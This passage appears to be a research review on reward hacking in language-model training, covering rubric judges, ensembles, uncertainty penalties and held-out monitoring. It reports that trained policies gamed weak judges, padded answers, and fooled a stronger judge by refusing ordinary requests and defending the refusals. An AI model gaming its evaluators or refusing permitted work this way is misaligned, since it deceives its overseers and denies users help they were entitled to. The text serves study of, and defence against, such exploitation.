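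Aouad and colleagues tested this growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used it to pick from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score it reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation between training sets, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. The slow growth also held when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

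The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest judge, a line in plain log M fit almost equally well, at 99.0%, although the square root fit significantly better for the two larger judges with noise-free labels. The fitted lines also include a constant, so the measured gains needn't have grown by exactly 40%. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and gave the judge one training update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and gave it 500 updates, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts or longer training.

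Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the KL budget in step with log M, where M is the number of labels, because a smaller budget wastes labels and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For 5,000 labels, log M is 8.5. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained judges on that many labels and chose KL targets of 6 and 10 nats. The match may be a coincidence, because Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, not a policy whose parameters change. They also used no human preferences.

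### A weak judge against a strong one

The judges in these experiments gave each response one overall score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in judges that check lists of criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions and varied only the judge. The weak judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% of both.

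They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians, using another model as the grader.

| Training step | Policy trained with the weak judge | Policy trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | **0.293** | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | **0.319** |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Under the weak judge, quality peaked at step 200 and then fell. The paper reports that this decline erased 25% of the gain, but the scores in its table give 19%. Under the strong judge, quality rose until step 350 and then roughly held. Each judge was used in only one run per subject, so the exact steps are unreliable, but the panel's scores for the medical policies showed the same contrast. The policy trained with the weak judge still finished well above its starting point, so a weak judge was better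 than no training if HealthBench is a fair measure.

To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at newly credited criteria, those the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. They called a credit incorrect if all three panel models rejected it. In the medical run, the incorrect share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Some of the rise could have occurred because the policy made fewer new genuine improvements late in training, which would raise the share even if the number of incorrect credits stayed the same. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points.

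The incorrect credits came from ordinary careless grading. The judges gave credit when a response met only one of several parts of a requirement, only implied what was required, or gave a related idea instead of the exact one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions.

The two judges were closer in their agreement with human experts than these results suggest. On medical criteria, the weak judge had a macro-F1 of 0.763 and the strong judge 0.802. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 0.805, hardly better than the strong judge, so some of the credits the panel rejected were probably correct. A four-point difference between the judges on fixed responses was enough to affect whether the policy got worse in training.

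### Why a better judge does not repair the criteria

HealthBench also scores responses against lists of criteria, so it can miss the same things that the training criteria miss. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the three panel models compare the starting model with the final medical policy trained by the strong judge. When given the criteria, the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy scored lower than the starting model.

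| Quality, rated without the criteria | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that about 90% of the criteria's total weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts that a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer can be wrong or padded. During training, the policy met more of the first kind of criterion (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of the second (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). Its responses became almost three times as long. Longer responses contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall.

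A perfect judge would have rewarded the same additions, because the responses did meet the criteria. This problem could easily undermine a value such as "Do not lecture the user when refusing". Suppose a list gives one point for not lecturing and nine points for explaining the refusal, describing the risks and suggesting other sources of help. A judge that applied every criterion correctly would still push the policy towards long refusals, and much of the added text could read as a lecture.

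The panel's verdict without criteria is weakened by its instructions, which were to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a short, accurate answer. These instructions directed the models to the faults that this training produces. The decline was also much smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The stronger judge reduced the fall in the overall rating by more than half on medical questions, and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions.

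### When the gold judge is fooled too

Gao and colleagues didn't expect their policies to manipulate a judge, because the models of 2022 were too weak, but they warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a policy with 8 billion parameters learned to fool much more capable judges. Trial and error, with reward for whatever works, is enough to produce this result without any intention to deceive.

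The study used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. Some, with up to 14 billion parameters, gave a score immediately, while others, with up to 8 billion, wrote out their reasoning first. The two kinds agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on fixed responses. But training a policy against the judges that scored immediately led to the usual over-optimisation, with rising proxy scores and falling gold scores, while training against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first led to a very high gold score.

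When Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the policy had learned a systematic way to mislead the gold judge instead of answering well, although they had already added a rule to the judge's instructions to guard against manipulative responses. The trick also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge. In creative writing, the policy won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several leading models.

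The high gold scores also conflict with the results of Raychev and colleagues, who got better policies from judges that answered immediately. Their gold judge answered immediately too, while Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned first, so each study may have favoured the training judges that most resembled its own gold judge.

### Which errors a policy learns to exploit

In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty judges and automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the damage depends most on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. The number of errors is a poor guide. Random errors mostly slow learning. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, a policy learning mathematics reached 72.0% accuracy when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were. Egashira and colleagues used a checker whose only error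 was to pass any response with one particular feature. The policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When a similar loophole worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

Gupta and Joshi note that most of the evidence is about mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used Qwen models. Judges of written values may behave differently.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to written values, because their judges check open-ended responses against criteria. They planted a bias in the reward, so they knew what the policy could exploit and didn't need a gold judge to reveal it. A 27-billion-parameter model first gave each response a normal score. The same model, with different instructions, then checked for one irrelevant feature,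 and responses with that feature got a bonus of 0.5. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in eight runs, one for each combination of four features (certain words, a certain tone, self-praise or a fixed layout) and two kinds of task.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. Exploitation started between steps 68 and 478, with the start defined as the point where the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses. In the other two runs, the policy probably used the feature too rarely in its normal writing to earn the bonus often.

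The policy found a bias toward a feature sooner when good responses already tended to have that feature. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if successful responses have the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. In the four runs where exploitation began by about step 300, the ratio was between 0.86 and 1.09. In the two where it began after step 450, it was 0.53 and 0.57. Training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it appears in, but when a feature appears mostly in poor answers, their low scores offset the bonus for having it. Six runs are not many, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

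Once exploitation began, its speed depended on how easily the policy could produce the exploited feature. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed layout, which the policy produced only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

A bias that the policy was slow to exploit could still do the most damage. On a test of instruction following, the policy scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a planted bias. With a planted bias it scored between 23.7 and 27.3, and the lowest score came from the run where exploitation started last. On health questions, the policy again exploited self-praise last, and that bias did the most damage, cutting the score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a bias raised it to 47.4.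 On a general benchmark judged by a language model, however, some of the biased policies scored as well as the unbiased one or better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge happened to reward the same features.

### Spotting the problem during training

In ordinary training, nobody knows which biases a judge has, so developers have to look for signs of them in the policy's responses. Wang and colleagues built an agent, a language model that can search files and run calculations, to do this from the training logs. The agent had access to the prompts, criteria, responses and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compared early responses with late ones, guessed what the policy was exploiting, and then narrowed down when the exploitation started. It detected the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimated starting points were off by 20 steps on average. Each run cost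 about five cents to check.

Two simpler monitors, which looked at a few responses from each of 16 steps without comparing steps, each missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. A friendly closing line or a tidy layout looks harmless in a single response and becomes suspicious only when it spreads through thousands. All six runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

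Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write responses with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same responses became when they removed the criteria. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising to the end of the run or close to it.

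The gap can show when a policy has stopped getting better at meeting the criteria, but not whether the criteria are good. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end, yet a panel judging without the criteria rated the final policy below the starting model.

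## What makes the judge harder to exploit?

Several changes to the judge or the reward slow exploitation, but none has reliably prevented it in long training runs. To know when to stop training, developers therefore also need a stronger judge whose scores aren't used in the reward, and people who read the policy's responses.

### Changing which criteria count

A criterion that counts at every step gives the policy a fixed target. If opening with a bulleted summary always earns the point for good organisation, training reinforces the habit on every prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, made the target less predictable by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step. The reward becomes

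$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where s_k and w_k are the verdict on criterion k and its weight, as before, and m_k is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. All responses to a prompt share one selection, because GRPO would otherwise compare responses marked against different lists.

Suppose a response leads its group by 4 points, and each criterion has a 50% chance of counting at each step. If the whole lead comes from one criterion worth 4 points, the lead is 4 at some steps and 0 at others. If it comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, the lead is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. The average lead is 2 in both cases. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a narrow advantage noisier without lowering its average. Yang and colleagues offer this argument as intuition, not an established mechanism.

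The researchers trained policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same responses to questions from separate benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini's grades gave the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's gave the gold score. The researchers tracked the gap between the two scores and the share of overclaimed criteria, which GPT-4o-mini marked as met and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score rose to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points.

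The table gives averages for the 8-billion-parameter policies over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medical: gold score | Medical: overclaimed | Science: gold score | Science: overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Leaving out 60% of the medical criteria lowered the gold score to 27.7%, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

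Dropout mainly helps developers who train for too long. The peak medical score was 31.5% with half the criteria left out and 31.2% without dropout, so stopping training at the peak would have worked about as well. On science questions, the policy trained with 50% dropout still lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

The medical gains may also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter policy twice on medical questions with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2%. The 7-point gain on science questions is less likely to be due to chance.

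Dropout is less effective when criteria are similar. If two criteria require the same thing, 50% dropout removes both only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain is relative to the run that averaged 23.1%. In the other pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

Rubric dropout takes one line of code and no extra calls to the judge. For stated values, though, some criteria should probably always count. If training sometimes ignores the criterion about dangerous instructions, a response containing them can score highest at those steps. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting such criteria but haven't tested it. Dropout also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, so a judge that fails to notice polite lectures will still miss them whenever the criterion about lecturing counts.

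### Updating the judge from written feedback

Relabelling responses as the policy changes can correct the judge, but labels don't include an explanation of what was wrong. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) instead updated the judge using an expert's written reviews. They trained the policy against the judge, collected reviews of the policy's latest responses, updated the judge and resumed training.

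Claude Opus models played the expert. This let the researchers also train a policy directly on the expert's scores, which would be impractical with people, and measure how much of the resulting improvement a cheaper judge could recover. The policy was Qwen3-8B in one task, writing short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other, planning experiments for AI alignment research. In each task, the judge started from the same model as the policy.

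| How the judge used the reviews | Stories: improvement recovered | Research plans: improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 8% | 39% |
| Guidance from the reviews in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Training on the reviews | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The savings are relative to training directly on the expert's scores. Putting guidance in the prompt didn't help with research plans, where the judge was already fairly good.

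A judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores did much worse. The policy over-optimised against this judge within 200 steps of every update, even though the judge had learned from as many responses as the most heavily trained review-writing judge. But it also scored responses without writing a review first, so the comparison can't separate the value of written feedback from the value of reasoning before scoring. In another test, judges trained on the written feedback alone did as well as judges trained on both feedback and scores, so human experts could skip the scoring.

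The reviews are still a lot of work. The lightest version of the training method used 3,000 reviews at the start and 1,500 more every 500 steps. At ten minutes each, the first 3,000 would take a person 500 hours.

Success is also measured only by the expert, Claude Opus, so if a policy learned to exploit it, the score would rise and the method would appear to work. This is a real risk, because training for too long on the expert's own scores made the policy's output collapse into a narrow range, and the researchers had to cut those runs short. They also ran each method only once or twice.

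### Using several judges

A response that exploits one judge may not fool another, so developers can train several and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine them: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The multiple is 0.5 in the invented example below.

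| Response | Five judges' scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | **1.4** | −1 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | **1.2** | **1.2** |

The average favours the suspicious response, while the two cautious rules favour the ordinary one.

Coste and colleagues trained five small judges on the same labels, changing only the random starting point of the output layer and the order of the data. A larger model supplied the labels and the gold scores. When the judges were used to pick the best of many responses, cautious rules for combining their scores prevented over-optimisation, even with a quarter of the labels wrong. In reinforcement learning, the rules only reduced over-optimisation, and preventing it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single judge required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably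 lowered the policy's final gold score.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results with human preference labels. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, so that the judges would differ in more than their final training. Summaries chosen by a single judge beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five judges that shared a pretrained model and 90% for five that didn't. However, pretraining several models is expensive.

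Even the more varied ensemble rewarded some of the same bad habits as its members. In training for helpfulness, the share of responses written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the labeled data. Summaries became twice as long. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty about close decisions but underestimate it for responses unlike any in the training data. The judges may all make the same wrong guess about such responses, so their agreement can be mistaken for confidence.

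*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this result. The loss from independent errors is proportional to one over the square root of the number of judges, so halving it takes four times as many judges, and adding judges does not reduce a bias they all share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several evaluator models gave a smoother reward than one, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics fell.

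Judges from different companies can also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

where φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. However many similar judges developers add, the total can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

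The test treated the majority verdicts of 100 people as the correct answers. Many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, but Kohli found that the models' errors remained strongly correlated after accounting for how much people disagreed. The judges weren't providing rewards, so the result shows how little variety a panel can contain but doesn't measure how quickly a policy would exploit the panel.

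### Lowering the reward when the judge is unsure

Subtracting the variance raises the question of how much to subtract. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an answer for a judge that outputs a distribution of plausible scores instead of one number:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right] \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

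μ is the mean of the distribution, σ² is its variance, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The approximation is exact when the scores are normally distributed. The formula gives the average score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is near zero, so it includes all three of Coste and colleagues' rules as special cases.

For the suspicious response in the table, the full formula gives 0.43 and the approximation gives 0.68 when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the weight used for news summaries in 2019, the full formula gives −0.84 and the approximation gives −5.8, far below the lowest of the five judges' scores. Hahami and colleagues recognise this problem but still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score. Their paper is theoretical and includes no training runs.

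Running several judges takes extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) makes this point and proposes an uncertainty estimate that needs less of both and works with an already trained judge. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes single judges that predict a distribution of scores, whose variance serves as the penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead lowers the reward when the judge's internal representation of a response is far from those of the starting model's responses. This could catch unfamiliar responses on which every judge agrees, but it would also penalise responses that are unfamiliar because they are better.

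*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) has the strongest reported result, a reduction in exploitation of up to 93.6%, but it tested simple grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models. In every version, the uncertainty penalty helps only if the judge is less certain when it is wrong. If a judge has learned to give high scores to long refusals with full confidence, the penalty won't lower those scores.

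### Letting the judge reason before scoring

Judges that write out their reasoning might notice faults they would miss if they only gave a quick score. When Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge, they also varied the amount of reasoning. Increasing an 8-billion-parameter judge's reasoning from about 43 tokens to about 980 raised its agreement with the gold judge from 79.9 to 89.3, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Training against the judge that reasoned least led to more over-optimisation.

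The reasoning judges and the policy each needed 32 GPUs, and a full run took about 120 hours. An alternative that needed less compute was to give a list of criteria from the gold judge to a 14-billion-parameter judge that answered immediately. This raised its agreement from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policy still exploited it.

Policies trained with reasoning judges got their high gold scores by manipulating the gold judge, so reasoning may only have changed which exploits worked. This happened only when the small judge had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Without that stage, policies over-optimised in the usual way. Imitation may have given the small judge the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the same tricks worked on both.

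Developers can also train a judge on tricks they have already found. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with judges of mathematical answers, in which this cut the average number of wrongly accepted responses during training from 655 to 42 over ten runs. But a new search found other short strings that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9–31% of the time.

### Monitoring with a judge that stays out of the reward

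Since these remedies don't prevent all exploitation, developers need to measure it during the run. Before training, they choose a stronger judge, set aside prompts that the policy won't train on, and decide what result will make them stop. At regular intervals, both judges score the same responses to those prompts. When Ye and Benton used guidance in the prompt, they had the expert score 100 responses every 50 steps, and paused to update the judge if the expert's average had fallen by a standard deviation or more. They checked this often because over-optimisation was hard to reverse.

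A strong judge is affordable for occasional checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost Yang and colleagues about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. If a policy generates 1,000 responses per step and GPT-4o-mini scores them all, having Sonnet also score 200 responses every 20 steps adds about 20% to the cost of judging. Using Sonnet instead of GPT-4o-mini for every response would multiply the cost by about 20.

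Keeping the stronger judge out of the reward also prevents the policy from learning that judge's weaknesses. Mixing it in occasionally may not achieve much. In tests on simple tasks that Gupta and Joshi review, using a fully reliable checker at every tenth step helped only with milder exploitation. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that fooled the ordinary checker.

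The clearest sign of exploitation is a proxy score that rises while the gold score falls. A constant difference in strictness between the two judges can't cause this, but it can cause a gap between their scores, so the size of the gap means little. A gap that widens while both scores rise is also normal.

People should also read a sample of responses without knowing which checkpoint wrote each one or how the judges scored it. They can compare an earlier and a later response to the same prompt in random order, choose the one that better fits the stated values, and note anything odd. Liu and colleagues found the manipulation by reading, and it was easy for a person to see because the policy kept refusing ordinary requests and defending the refusals.

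### What if both judges make the same mistakes?

The gold judge's score can keep rising while the responses get worse. This happened in Liu and colleagues' study, and rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the manipulation didn't solve the problem. Requiring more judges to agree offers limited protection. When all nine models in Kohli's study gave the same answer, that answer was still wrong 9% of the time.

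It helps to choose a held-out judge that is less closely related to the training judge. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their policies with a larger judge trained on the same preference data and with another model that had never seen those data, and the unrelated model revealed more over-optimisation. A developer whose training judge learned from GPT-4o's labels should therefore avoid GPT-4o as the held-out judge. It also helps to have the held-out judge score some responses without the training criteria, because otherwise both judges will miss faults that the criteria omit.

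Mistakes that judges share usually hide a problem rather than create a false alarm, so a clear fall in the gold score is a good reason to stop training, while a rise is only weak evidence that training is going well. A false alarm is still possible if the held-out judge gives lower scores for a harmless change in style, which is another reason to have people read the responses. Human readers can also share mistakes, as the raters who favoured copied summaries did in 2019. Asking them to explain their choices makes these mistakes easier to notice.

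### A worked monitoring decision

All numbers in this example are invented. A developer is training a policy to follow the value "do not lecture the user when refusing". Every 100 steps, the proxy and gold judges score the policy's refusals to the same 200 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard error of a change in the gold score is 1.5 points. The developer has decided to pause training if the gold score falls more than 3 points below its best while the proxy score rises.

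| Step | Proxy score | Gold score | Change from best gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 48 | – |
| 100 | 61 | 56 | – |
| 200 | 70 | 61 | – |
| 300 | 76 | 62 | – |
| 400 | 81 | 60 | −2 |
| 500 | 85 | 57 | −5 |

The fall at step 400 is small enough to be chance, so training continues. But the developer asks people to compare 100 pairs of refusals from steps 300 and 400. They prefer the step 300 refusal in 56 pairs, which could also be chance.

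At step 500, the fall in the gold score exceeds the limit, and the developer pauses the run. The best of several noisy scores is partly luck, so both judges score the checkpoints from steps 300 and 500 again on 200 new prompts. The gold score is still 4 points lower at step 500. In a new blind comparison, readers prefer the refusals from step 300 in 66 of 100 pairs, and many note that those from step 500 end with a paragraph of gentle moral advice.

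The developer then looks for the cause. At step 300, the training judge passed 24 of the 200 refusals that the held-out judge marked as lectures. At step 500, it passed 62. The training judge is missing a kind of lecture that has become more common. The developer therefore returns to the checkpoint from step 300, has people label refusals from step 500, retrains the judge on them and resumes training.

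If the gold score had risen to 66 at step 500 and the readers had still preferred the earlier refusals, the developer should also have stopped. Both judges would be overlooking the lectures, and labels from the held-out judge would only reinforce the training judge's mistake. The developer would need either labels from people or a more precise criterion, such as "give at most one sentence of explanation", as well as a different held-out judge for the next run.
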